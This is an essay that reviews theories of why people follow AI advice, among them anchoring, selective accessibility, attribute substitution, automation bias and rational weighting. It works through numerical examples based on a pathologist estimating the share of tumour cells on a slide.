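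Searching a slide differs from searching memory. It is hard to notice that a fact hasn't come to mind, but the sparse regions stay on the screen and she can go back to them. Her answer could also be one-sided without any priming, just because she looked at too few of those regions. Tests that fail to find priming therefore don't rule out a selective search, and evidence of a selective search would not confirm the original model.

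The best early evidence on search comes from Chapman and Johnson, who asked 24 students how much rent they would pay for various apartments. A computer showed each apartment next to a very good or very bad one that served as the anchor. Students used the mouse to open boxes containing descriptions of distance to campus, appearance and safety. In the control group, they looked longer at features that resembled the anchor. They spent about 1.6 seconds on the apartment's best feature when the anchor was good and 1.3 seconds when it was bad. For its worst feature, the times were 1.3 and 1.5 seconds.

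An apartment with three features is not much like a number on a screen, and it isn't clear that looking caused the anchoring. Students who opened the box for the best feature more often, relative to the worst, tended to offer higher rents, but the correlation was only 0.28. The correlation with looking time was weaker and not significant. Eye-tracking can test the idea more directly with numerical anchors.

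Experience may not protect the pathologist, because it gives her more evidence to select from. In another of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, students who first listed their habits that affected their health were later more influenced by an anchor when estimating deaths from heart disease and cancer. The same procedure with crime had a weaker, non-significant effect. But listing habits is a poor proxy for expertise, and a real expert may also know enough to recognise a wrong estimate.

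Some systems select part of the evidence that the user sees. Frei, Oberson and Baumann (2023), in *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, studied 69 pathologists using a tool that marked the cells it had classed as tumour and gave the percentage of tumour cells. A pathologist who follows the markings may see mostly evidence for the tool's figure, whatever her own search habits. But the markings also let her spot a patch of immune cells that the tool has wrongly classed as tumour, which she could not do from the percentage alone.

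There is also some doubt about which hypothesis people test. Grau and Bohner (2014), in *Anchoring Revisited*, argue that asking whether the answer is higher or lower than an anchor implies that the two are not equal. Only 3 of the 2,650 answers in their first study matched the anchor exactly. They think people recall whatever fits their own reply of "higher" or "lower". Anchoring was strong when people placed the answer beyond the anchor, for example above a high anchor, and absent on average when they did not. This is weak evidence, because people who were going to guess high anyway are more likely to say "higher". The objection also matters less for AI advice, because a recommendation of 60% is a claim that the answer is 60%, and it is natural to check that claim.

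### Considering the opposite

If anchoring comes from recalling one-sided evidence, telling people to be careful should do little, because they don't know what they have failed to recall. Wilson and colleagues had already found that warning people about anchoring did not reduce it, even when the warning included the direction of the bias. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) reasoned in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* that people should instead look for evidence against the anchor. This remedy, known as considering the opposite, is meant to make the neglected facts as easy to recall as the others.

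They tested it on 60 car mechanics and dealers at their workplaces. An experimenter arrived in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent and asked whether the car was still worth fixing. He told some experts that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. He also told half of the experts that a friend had thought the figure was too low (if it was 2,800) or too high (if it was 5,000), and asked for arguments against the figure. Then he asked each expert for a price.

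| | After 5,000 marks | After 2,800 marks | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for arguments | 3,563 | 2,520 | 0.47 |
| Arguments against the anchor | 3,130 | 2,783 | 0.16 |

Asking the experts for arguments cut the index by about two thirds, even though they had the car in front of them. It did not clearly make their estimates more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if a dealer was buying it and 4,500 if a dealer was selling it. Arguing against the high anchor moved the average estimate from inside that range to below it.

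The experimenter's question may also have worked as advice, because it included the friend's opinion, which pointed away from the anchor. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer considered the related possibility that mechanics had been too polite to contradict a customer until he invited criticism. They therefore ran a second study with anchors that they described to participants as random. After seeing 20% or 80%, 31 students estimated the chances of two events in German politics. Some listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none.

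The arguments moved estimates in the direction they supported, whatever the anchor. Students who argued against the high anchor even gave lower final estimates, on average, than students who argued against the low one. Considering the opposite seems to have added a second influence without removing the anchor's, and this second influence can be too strong.

Chapman and Johnson had already found similar results for opposing reasons. In 1993 they asked students how likely American troops were to go to the former Yugoslavia, with anchors of 30% and 70%. The anchoring index was 0.60 among students who gave no reasons, 0.43 among those who gave a reason that fitted the anchor and 0.15 among those who gave a reason against it. The fall from 0.60 to 0.43 was not significant, which suggests that people think of supporting reasons without prompting. In a later experiment, asking for an opposing reason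 again weakened the effect. The anchors in that experiment were digits from students' own social security numbers, so politeness or deference to a friend's opinion can't easily explain the result.

For the pathologist, the remedy would be a question such as "What on this slide suggests a figure below 60%?" She might then check the two sparse regions she had skipped, and averaging all six regions would give her the correct 40%. But in these experiments the researchers decided which way people should argue, and with a new slide nobody knows whether the AI's estimate is too high or too low. If 60% was correct, the same question could lead her away from the right answer. Asking for reasons in both directions would be safer. In 1997, Strack and Mussweiler similarly suggested having people compare the quantity with two values instead of one.

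## Theory: asking what the system said instead of what is true

In both accounts so far, the pathologist tries to judge the slide and the AI's number distorts her judgment. In the third, she hardly judges the slide at all and gives the system's estimate as if it were her own. This account applies attribute substitution, which Kahneman and the psychologist Shane Frederick proposed in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002) to explain what several well-known errors of judgment have in common.

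### A hard question and an easier one

Kahneman (2018), the online text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, restates the model with the example of someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year. Few people know the answer, so the person may consider how easily they can think of couples who broke up quickly. The proportion is the target attribute, which is what the person was asked to judge. The ease of thinking of examples is the heuristic attribute, which is the easier thing the person judges instead. If examples come to mind easily, the person gives a high proportion.

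Substitution happens only when the target attribute is hard to judge. A related attribute must also come to mind easily, either because people assess it automatically, as they do with resemblance, or because something has just drawn their attention to it. Finally, the person must leave the easy answer uncorrected. Kahneman and Frederick think that fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) produces the answer and that slower, deliberate thinking (System 2) can accept, correct or reject it.

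Kahneman expects people usually to accept the easy answer, because it bears on the question and feels right. They can accept it even when they know how to find the correct one. Kahneman and Frederick recall a survey of 84 people at psychology conferences in 1969, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. The respondents put too much confidence in the results of small samples, although most of them could have worked out the correct answers with a quick calculation.

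The main evidence for the model comes from an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973. It used a description of Tom W., a fictional graduate student who is intelligent and orderly, not very creative and given to corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. This group learned that the description came from dubious personality tests he had taken in high school, so they should have relied mostly on the sizes of the fields.

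Kahneman and Tversky had written the description to fit the smaller fields, and the rankings by resemblance and by size had a correlation of −0.65. The rankings by likelihood had a correlation of 0.97 with the rankings by resemblance, when the sizes of the fields should have made that correlation negative.

Different people made the different rankings, so the 0.97 correlation can't come from anyone trying to keep their answers consistent. But it is a correlation between group averages for only nine fields, so some students could have allowed for the sizes of the fields without changing it much. The students may also have taken "likely" to mean "similar", though Kahneman finds this hard to believe of educated people and thinks they didn't notice that they were answering a different question.

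A 1988 study is closer to the case of AI advice, because the researchers' own question brought the substitute to mind. College students said how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. In Kahneman's interpretation, the dating question gave students a feeling about their love lives, which they then reported as their general happiness.

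Selective accessibility could also explain this result. The question about dates may have reminded students of facts about their love lives, and they may then have judged their general happiness, as asked, but from a one-sided set of facts. We can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is correct.

### Whether an anchor is a substitute

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman listed three main heuristics: anchoring, representativeness (judging likelihood by resemblance) and availability (judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind). Kahneman states that the new definition in the 2002 model "excludes anchoring effects", because an anchor makes a particular value of the target attribute easier to bring to mind but does not replace that attribute with another.

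If the pathologist judges the share of tumour cells by how dark the slide looks, she has replaced one attribute with another and has to convert darkness into a percentage. If she instead sees a wheel of fortune stop at 60 and her estimate rises, she is still thinking about the share of tumour cells, but 60% comes to mind more readily than other values. This is close to selective accessibility, except that Mussweiler and Strack think the anchor also makes evidence for that value easier to recall.

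Strack and Mussweiler had already suggested in 1997 that anchoring is "less a heuristic and more an effect". They compared it to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a narrow category to be more likely than a broader one that contains it. For example, people think seven-letter words ending in "ing" are more common than seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, because "ing" words are easier to think of. People make the same mistake about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Kahneman reports that 89% ranked her as more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, presumably because the first description sounds more like her. People rely on ease of recall in the first case and resemblance in the second, but make the same error. Estimates that end up close to an anchor could likewise have several causes.

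An AI recommendation fits the definition of a substitute better than the number on a wheel does. Kahneman requires the heuristic attribute to be related to the target, and the wheel's number is not. A reasonably accurate AI system's estimate is related to the share of tumour cells, and reading it takes no effort. Attribute substitution could therefore explain the pull of AI advice, even though it was never meant to explain the pull of arbitrary numbers. Experiments with arbitrary numbers can show that other processes are enough to produce a pull, but they can't refute attribute substitution as an account of AI advice.

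The same 60% on a screen might make 60% come to mind more easily while the pathologist judges the slide, or it might be her answer to the easier question of what the system said. Under insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility, she uses what she knows about the slide, but starts from a poor estimate or considers only part of the evidence. Under attribute substitution, she doesn't need the slide to reach 60%, and uses it only if she goes on to check that figure.

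If she does check, the accounts overlap. Kahneman expects people who notice a problem with their intuitive answer to adjust it, usually by too little. The pathologist might take 60% from the screen, notice the sparse regions and lower her estimate to 50%. Substitution would then explain why she started at 60%, and insufficient adjustment would explain why she stopped at 50%. If the 60% had also led her to examine the dense regions first, selective accessibility would have played a part. The three accounts are competing explanations of any one step, but evidence for one doesn't rule out the others in the same judgment.

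### Automated cues as a replacement for checking

Automation researchers had reached a similar idea before Kahneman and Frederick published their model. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper on airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Their wording draws on earlier work on heuristics and on the view that people are "cognitive misers" who avoid mental effort when they can.

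In Kahneman and Frederick's attribute substitution, a person judges one attribute in place of another, whereas in Mosier and colleagues' heuristic replacement, a cue takes the place of an activity, such as reading the gauges and comparing them with the computer. A pilot who skips the gauges may know that she is relying on the computer, so heuristic replacement doesn't have to go unnoticed.

Both ideas can explain errors of omission. A pilot who should be judging whether the plane has drifted from its altitude may instead go by whether an alarm has sounded, and take silence to mean that the plane hasn't drifted. Insufficient adjustment can't easily explain this, because without an alarm she has no value to adjust from.

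In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how often students made both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. The 80 students kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions that the instruments contradicted. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 among students without the aid.

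The students who followed wrong instructions may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and given them too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with three sets of written scenarios in which nobody had to look for anything. In one set, 70 students imagined flying a plane with engine trouble. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Students made 18 choices about which engine to turn off, with different figures for the reliability of the computer and the gauges. For example, the computer might be right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%.

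Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, and similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant averaged −0.01 and 0.04, so none showed an overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make these errors because they act before checking other sources, which she calls "short-circuited analysis", not because they check the gauges and then discount them.

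This is only moderate evidence. In the plane scenario, the average of about zero came from two clusters of students, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. The design also made careless reliance unlikely. Kahneman warns against studying intuitive judgments by giving the same people many versions of a problem, because the changes between versions show them what is supposed to matter. Students who read a new pair of reliability figures for every choice would naturally compare them. Someone at work seldom has such figures, and may look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

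Some students in the flight task may also have followed the aid because pressing a button seemed safer than doing nothing, rather than because the advice came from a computer. The wrong instructions always told them to do something. In the car and power plant scenarios, people tended to side with whichever source recommended action. The average score in the power plant scenario was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did.

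### When the substitute is another agent's answer

The people who judged Tom W. came up with the substitute themselves, by comparing him with the students they imagined in each field. An AI system supplies an answer already in the right units. The pathologist can copy that number without converting darkness or resemblance into a percentage, so the simplest form of this account predicts that people will adopt a recommendation either completely or not at all.

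Using another agent's answer also changes which mistakes to expect. People who judge likelihood by resemblance tend to neglect the sizes of groups, whatever the question, whereas people who use an AI's answer will make the AI's mistakes. If the software counts immune cells as tumour cells, the user's estimates will be too high on slides with many immune cells, and a software update could remove the error without any change in how the user thinks. Researchers therefore can't recognise this kind of substitution by a characteristic error, as they can with representativeness. The AI's answer can also be better than the one it replaces, because the AI may have found something in the image that the user would have missed.

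It is also less clear that the pathologist would fail to notice the substitution. Nothing marks an impression of resemblance as the answer to a different question, whereas a number in a box labelled "AI estimate" plainly came from somewhere else. She is unlikely to forget that she read it, but she may not notice how little of her answer came from the slide. After seeing 60%, she might glance at the image, feel that it looks like about 60%, and mistake that feeling for an independent judgment.

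A person can also have an opinion about another agent. The pathologist may think that the software is more accurate than she is, or that it does badly on samples from a particular organ. If she thinks it is more accurate, she may follow it because she trusts it rather than because its answer was the easiest one to give.

### Trusting the system too much

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias*, call this the overtrust account and contrast it with the view that people follow automated cues to save effort. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its abilities justify. It can come from the system's reputation or good experiences with it. They cite a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased participants' trust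 in it, even though they had learned that it made twice as many errors as they did.

Which account fits better may depend on how much work it takes to check the computer's answer. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Skitka and others in which believing that computers make better decisions was only weakly related to following wrong instructions. In earlier work by the same group, where all the relevant information was easy to see, that belief strongly predicted whether people followed the computer. If the evidence is already in front of people, effort can't explain much, and the remaining differences between them are more likely to reflect trust. But many people who have to search for the evidence will stop at the computer's answer, whatever they think of computers.

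Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to define two kinds of automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows a cue without consulting evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the cue anyway. In both cases, the contrary evidence must be something that a person in that role could reasonably have found and understood. For example, a pathologist with ten seconds per slide would not count as biased for missing a detail that takes five minutes to find.

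In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists adopted a recommendation that conflicted with their own earlier assessment in 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help. This improved the estimate in 29 cases and made it worse in 38, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But the sessions were two weeks apart, so a pathologist who had first said 40% might not have remembered it when the AI recommended 60%, and might not have looked closely at the slide again. Her answer would then fit weak automation bias just as well.

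A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues is better evidence because participants judged the situation shortly before they saw the advice. They decided whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's past choices. Among those who thought the other player was very likely not to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. These participants had a reason not to cooperate and had already stated their view of the situation, so a failure to look at the evidence can't easily explain why so many followed the AI.

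Jovchevski and colleagues reject the objection that such people aren't biased because deferring may be sensible when they are unsure of their own judgment and have found the system reliable. They argue that overtrust depends on how well reliance matches the system's abilities, not on the person's confidence. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, but an AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data included too few people with such incomes, but defers because the system is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased however unsure the officer felt.

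The loan officer seems to be making a mistake mainly because he knows of a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. Without such a reason, a wrong outcome is poor evidence of overtrust. Suppose a pathologist is right about 70% of samples when she decides whether they hold enough tumour cells, an AI system is right about 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 samples, they will disagree on about 34, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. If she can't tell which 27, she does best to follow it every time, even though she will give up a correct answer on 7 samples. Testing whether she trusts the system too much therefore requires comparing the harmful changes with the helpful ones. Rosbach's 38 harmful changes outnumber the 29 helpful ones, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

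### Whether knowing deference is substitution

Someone who knowingly defers is not substituting by Kahneman's definition, because people who substitute don't realise that they are answering a different question. He expects those who do realise it to change or abandon their answer. A pathologist who thinks "I would say 40%, but the software is usually better than I am" has noticed the difference and still answers 60%. She has the original question in mind and treats the software's estimate as the best evidence about it. Jovchevski and colleagues call this epistemic deference, which means giving a judgment more authority than one's own because of its source.

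The distinction between weak and strong automation bias doesn't settle which cases are substitution, though. It depends on whether the person took account of contrary evidence, while substitution depends on whether she noticed what she was doing. If the true share is 40% and she answers 60%, there are four possibilities:

| | She doesn't notice that her answer came from the AI | She knows that her answer came from the AI |
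|---|---|---|
| **She doesn't look for contrary evidence (weak)** | She glances at the slide and feels that it looks like 60% | She accepts the 60% to save time |
| **She has seen contrary evidence (strong)** | She sees the sparse regions, but they don't change her impression of 60% | She thinks the share is 40% but trusts the AI more |

Only the cases in the first column are attribute substitution in Kahneman's sense. Accepting the 60% to save time is still heuristic replacement as Mosier and colleagues define it, because the cue takes the place of checking. Overtrust explains the case at the bottom right better than the others, provided that the AI doesn't deserve the trust.

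People can also follow a system that they neither trust nor mistake for their own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that software could reliably predict whether someone would reoffend. They preferred to use it anyway because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. A pathologist in a similar position might write down the system's 60% while still believing 40%, and her weight of advice, calculated from the written answer alone, would be 1.

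## What each account predicts for the same recommendation

Suppose the pathologist would answer 40% if she worked alone, but this time she sees the AI's estimate before she judges the slide. Each account predicts her answer once a few numbers are filled in. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Stopping at the edge of the plausible range

Under insufficient adjustment, her answer depends on her plausible range, which is again 30% to 50%. If the AI's estimate is 60%, she adjusts down to 50% and stops. Her answer is then 10 points above her unaided answer, while the AI's estimate is 20 points above it, so the pull is 10/20, or 0.5. If the AI's estimate is 80%, she also stops at 50%, and the pull is 10/40, or 0.25. If the AI's estimate is 45%, it is already within her range, so she accepts it unchanged and the pull is 1.

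Once the advice is outside her range, making it more extreme doesn't change her answer. The pull falls only because the distance to the advice grows. A wildly wrong AI therefore distorts her estimate no more than a moderately wrong one, but she adopts an error of 5 points in full.

This pattern depends on the rule for stopping, which differs between versions of adjustment. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* suggests that people avoid large adjustments. If the pathologist refused to move more than 20 points, she would still go from 60% to 50%, but from 80% she would get only as far as 60%, a pull of 0.5 both times. Lieder and colleagues also expect the bias to grow roughly in proportion to the distance. In the earlier example, three steps that each closed a quarter of the remaining gap took her from 80% to about 57%. The same three steps would take her from 60% to about 48%, a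 pull of 0.42 both times.

### Counting some of the evidence twice

For selective accessibility, imagine that five regions of the slide suggest 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Their average is 40%, her unaided answer. An AI estimate of 60% makes her pay more attention to the regions that fit it, so the two nearest to the advice count double:

$$\frac{20 + 30 + 40 + 2 \cdot 50 + 2 \cdot 60}{7} \approx 44.3$$

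The pull is 4.3/20, or 0.21. With advice of 80%, the nearest regions are still those at 50% and 60%, so she again answers 44.3% and the pull falls to 0.11. With advice of 45%, the regions at 40% and 50% count double, so she answers 41.4% and the pull rises to 0.29.

These pulls are small because I arbitrarily chose double counting, but the evidence does limit how large they can be. Even if she looked only at the two regions nearest to 80%, she would answer 55%. If all five regions suggested 40%, no selection among them would change her answer.

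The calculation for 80% also assumes that she treats a region at 60% as support for 80%. She might instead decide that nothing on the slide fits the AI's estimate and stop considering that estimate.

### Copying by half of the people

Attribute substitution is easiest to see in a group. Suppose every pathologist in a department would estimate 40% without advice. When the AI gives advice, half of them report its estimate as their own and the other half still say 40%. The average answer is then 50% after advice of 60%, and 60% after advice of 80%. The pull is 0.5 both times, although nobody answers near the average, and after advice of 80% every answer is 20 points away from the average.

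Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) use a similar mixture in their model of advice taking. Each person declines the advice with some probability, adopts it with some probability and otherwise compromises, so the mean weight on advice depends on how often each response occurs. Such mixtures seem to be common with human advisers. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, cite four experiments by Soll and Larrick in which people chose one of the two estimates outright in close to half of cases and took the simple average in about 20%. Choosing one estimate isn't by itself evidence of substitution, because people can knowingly pick the one they trust more.

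The prediction of two separate groups of answers also assumes that people who doubt the number they copied from the AI discard it completely. If they only partly correct it, as Kahneman expects, some of the department will finish between 40% and 60%, as the other accounts also predict.

### What the AI's accuracy would justify

Whether any of these answers is a mistake depends on how much weight the AI deserves. Suppose the pathologist's errors and the AI's are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low. If she gives the AI a weight of $w$, the variance of her final error (its average squared size) is

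$$(1-w)^2 \cdot \text{own error variance} + w^2 \cdot \text{AI error variance}.$$

This is smallest when

$$w = \frac{\text{own error variance}}{\text{own error variance} + \text{AI error variance}}.$$

Bednarik and Schultze also assume that errors follow a normal distribution, and they derive the same weight by finding the most likely true value given both estimates. Rational weighting here means using this weight.

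If she and the AI are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5, and she should answer 50% after advice of 60% and 60% after advice of 80%. If the standard deviation of the AI's errors is half of hers, their variance is a quarter of hers, so the weight is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and she should answer 56% and 72%. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, notes that anchoring can produce a bias when people start from weak anchors or adjust too little. The AI's estimate is not a weak anchor in the second case, because it is twice as precise as hers.

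The best answer depends heavily on these assumptions. If she and the AI tend to mistake the same immune cells for tumour cells, their errors are correlated. If the AI's errors are half as large as hers and the correlation is 0.5, the best weight on its estimate is exactly 1, because her own estimate adds nothing useful. If the AI is biased, she should correct for that first. Suppose she knows that it overestimates by 30 points on average and that its remaining errors are about as large as hers. She should then correct its 60% to 30% and answer 35%, moving away from the AI's original figure.

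She also needs to know how accurate the AI is. Bednarik and Schultze calculate the effect of misjudging this. If she and the AI are equally accurate but she thinks its error variance is three times hers, she gives its figure a weight of 0.25 instead of the ideal 0.5. This still reduces her error variance by 37.5%, compared with 50% at 0.5. So a weight moderately different from the ideal may do little harm, and it may reflect a wrong belief about the AI instead of a flaw in how she combines the two figures.

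For yes-or-no recommendations, the equivalent is Bayes' rule. Imagine that the pathologist, after looking at a sample, thinks there is a 10% chance that it holds too few tumour cells for a genetic test. The AI flags 90% of inadequate samples and wrongly flags 10% of adequate ones. If it flags this sample, the probability that the sample is inadequate is

$$\frac{0.9 \cdot 0.1}{0.9 \cdot 0.1 + 0.1 \cdot 0.9} = 0.5.$$

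In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues suggest that people who rely too much on AI leave out their own 10% estimate and answer the question of how likely the outcome is by judging how good the evidence is. Someone who did this would be 90% sure that the sample was inadequate, because the AI catches 90% of inadequate samples.

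### Why the size of the pull settles so little

The table below collects the predicted averages, with the pull in brackets.

| | Advice of 45% | Advice of 60% | Advice of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment, range of 30% to 50% | 45 (1) | 50 (0.5) | 50 (0.25) |
| Selective accessibility, double counting | 41.4 (0.29) | 44.3 (0.21) | 44.3 (0.11) |
| Attribute substitution by half the people | 42.5 (0.5) | 50 (0.5) | 60 (0.5) |
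| Rational weighting, equal errors | 42.5 (0.5) | 50 (0.5) | 60 (0.5) |

The last two rows are identical, even though one describes people copying a number without noticing and the other describes ideal use of evidence, so a pull of 0.5 can't show which account is correct. Pulls of about this size occur in practice. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* estimated weights of 0.65 on advice from a company's AI and 0.55 on advice from either a personal AI or a human expert. The ordinary weight of advice, after clipping and leaving out advice close to the first forecast, was 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert, so the figure also depends on the measure used.

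Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an AI's advice an average weight of about 0.54, which they take to suggest moderate anchoring. They also say that a weight of 0.5 is generally rational for independent, well-intentioned advice. Without knowing how accurate the doctors and the AI were, we can't tell how much of the 0.54 was due to bias.

A second piece of advice would not necessarily separate the accounts, even though the pull falls with distance in the first two rows and stays constant in the others. Each account can be made to predict 50% whether the advice is 60% or 80%. Selective accessibility predicts 50% for both if the two nearest regions count six times instead of twice. Substitution does too if half of the people copy 60% but only a quarter copy 80%, perhaps because 80% looks wrong to more of them.

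Rational weighting can also produce a pull that shrinks with distance, if the AI sometimes fails. Suppose the pathologist's errors and the AI's normally have a standard deviation of 10 points, but in 5% of cases the AI malfunctions and gives a random figure between 0% and 100%. A 20-point gap between their estimates is quite ordinary, so she should still treat the AI's estimate as sound and answer about 49.5%. A 40-point gap is so rare when the AI is working that the chance of a malfunction rises to about 50%. She should then give the AI half its usual weight and answer about 49.9%.

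Uncertainty doesn't distinguish the accounts well either. Less certain people have wider plausible ranges, are more likely to face mixed evidence, find the question harder and make larger errors, so all four accounts can explain why they would follow the AI more.

### Where individual answers fall

Some differences between the accounts' predictions don't show up in averages. Suppose three groups of pathologists would estimate 30%, 40% and 50% on their own, and all of them see an AI estimate of 60%. For the insufficient-adjustment account, assume that each pathologist accepts values within 10 points of their unaided answer.

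| | Unaided 30% | Unaided 40% | Unaided 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Attribute substitution by half of each group | 30 or 60 | 40 or 60 | 50 or 60 | 50 |
| Rational weighting, equal errors | 45 | 50 | 55 | 50 |

The averages are all 50%, but adjustment leaves the groups as far apart as they were, while rational weighting halves the distances between them. Substitution produces a cluster of answers at exactly 60% and leaves the rest unchanged. Selective accessibility would probably shift each group by an amount that depends on its evidence, without a cluster at 60%.

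The pattern in every row would be harder to see in real data, because pathologists differ in how certain they are and how much they trust the AI. A cluster of answers at 60% is also ambiguous. People who find 60% believable stop there under insufficient adjustment, and people who think the AI is far more accurate than they are may copy it on purpose. A gap between the two groups of answers would be better evidence for copying than the cluster.

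### If the pathologist answers first

All of this assumes she sees the AI's estimate before forming her own. If she has already written down 40%, she may start from that number instead, and insufficient adjustment would then make her rely on the AI too little rather than too much.

Suppose she and the AI are equally accurate, so the best estimate is 50%, midway between her 40% and the AI's 60%. Suppose also that she knows both figures and would accept any estimate within 5 points of the best one. If she starts from the AI's 60%, she stops at 55%, a pull of 0.75. If she starts from her own 40%, she stops at 45%, a pull of 0.25. She has the same information in both cases, but relies on the AI too much in the first and too little in the second.

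The effect of distance also reverses with the starting point. With advice of 80%, the best answer is 60%. If she starts from the advice, she stops at 65% and the pull falls from 0.75 to 0.63, whereas if she starts from her own answer, she stops at 55% and the pull rises from 0.25 to 0.38. With advice of 45%, the best answer is 42.5%, so the advice and her own answer are both acceptable. She keeps whichever she started from, so the pull is 1 if she saw the advice first and 0 if she answered first.

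*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* includes a similar idea, a region around the first answer in which people treat advice as practically the same as their own view. Beyond that region, it compares two models. In social judgment theory, which psychologists developed to explain attitude change, moderately distant advice moves people the most and very distant advice moves them less. In the stimulus-response model, more distant advice always moves people further, though possibly by smaller and smaller amounts. If advice of 60% moves the pathologist 10 points, advice of 80% might move her 6 points in the first model and 15 in the second. The pull falls from 0.5 in both models, to 0.15 in the first and 0.38 in the second, so researchers also need to look at the movement in points to tell the models apart. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), for example,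 people's initial distance from an AI's ranking correlated with how much they changed their decisions, but they also judged more distant advice to be less right.

People could also favour their first answer for reasons unrelated to stepwise adjustment. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) propose that holding a prior opinion biases people towards giving others' opinions less weight than their own. Himmelstein and Budescu put the usual mean weight of advice at 0.2 to 0.3, well below the 0.5 that would suit an adviser as good as the person advised. Selective accessibility can explain this, because a pathologist who has just found reasons for 40% still has them in mind when she sees a figure of 60% given without reasons. Attribute substitution should also become less common, because she has already answered the hard question.

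If people weight evidence rationally, the order should make no difference, because 40% and 60% are the same evidence whichever comes first. An effect of order therefore suggests that something other than rational weighting is involved. But the comparison is fair only if people who see the advice first also form their own opinion of the slide. If they don't, they have less information of their own and should rationally rely more on the AI.

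Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing people who saw advice before answering with people who answered first. Those who saw the advice first adjusted away from it and gave fewer answers close to it. This is a problem for the simple adjustment loop, in which people accept believable advice without changing it. *Some Advice on Advice*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, adds that people who answered first did not push away from good advice and were less influenced by bad advice. If people who see advice first start from it and stop adjusting too soon, we would expect bad advice to influence them more. Their movement away from good advice needs a separate explanation, and Rader and colleagues link it to people's confidence in the advice.

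Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may help when the advice is bad but still leave them underusing good advice. Mikhaylova and colleagues warn that this order can replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

### Time, credibility and remedies

Under insufficient adjustment, interrupting the pathologist should leave her closer to her starting point, as in the step equation, but only if her steps all go in the same direction. Röseler and colleagues now suggest that people may adjust back and forth. For example, the pathologist might drop from 60% to 45% and then return to 50%. Interrupting her after the first step would leave her further from the AI's estimate than letting her finish.

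Substitution predicts more copying under time pressure if people have less chance to check their first answer. Kahneman's *Maps of Bounded Rationality* lists time pressure, a second mental task and a good mood among the things that make intuitive errors harder to avoid. Selective accessibility makes no clear prediction, because the pathologist could spend extra time on neglected regions of the slide or on those she has already examined. Rational weighting can predict a larger shift toward the AI's answer. If she and the AI were equally accurate before, and hurrying doubles the size of her errors, the right weight on the AI's answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

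Varying the source of the number distinguishes the accounts better than varying time pressure. If the pathologist is told that the 60% came from a random number generator, rational weighting predicts no pull toward it. Substitution also predicts none, because a random number is unrelated to the slide. Insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility still predict answers of 50% and 44.3%, respectively, as long as she considers the number. A pull from numbers that people know to be random is therefore evidence for those two accounts.

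With real AI systems, rational weighting predicts that the pull will rise steadily with how accurate people believe the system is. The other accounts can produce the same result with an extra assumption, for example that trust in the source changes which values seem plausible. Mikhaylova and colleagues point out that people given less reliable evidence often seem to lose confidence in their prediction without changing it. If this happens with AI advice, a pathologist warned about the system could still write down 60% but be less sure of it.

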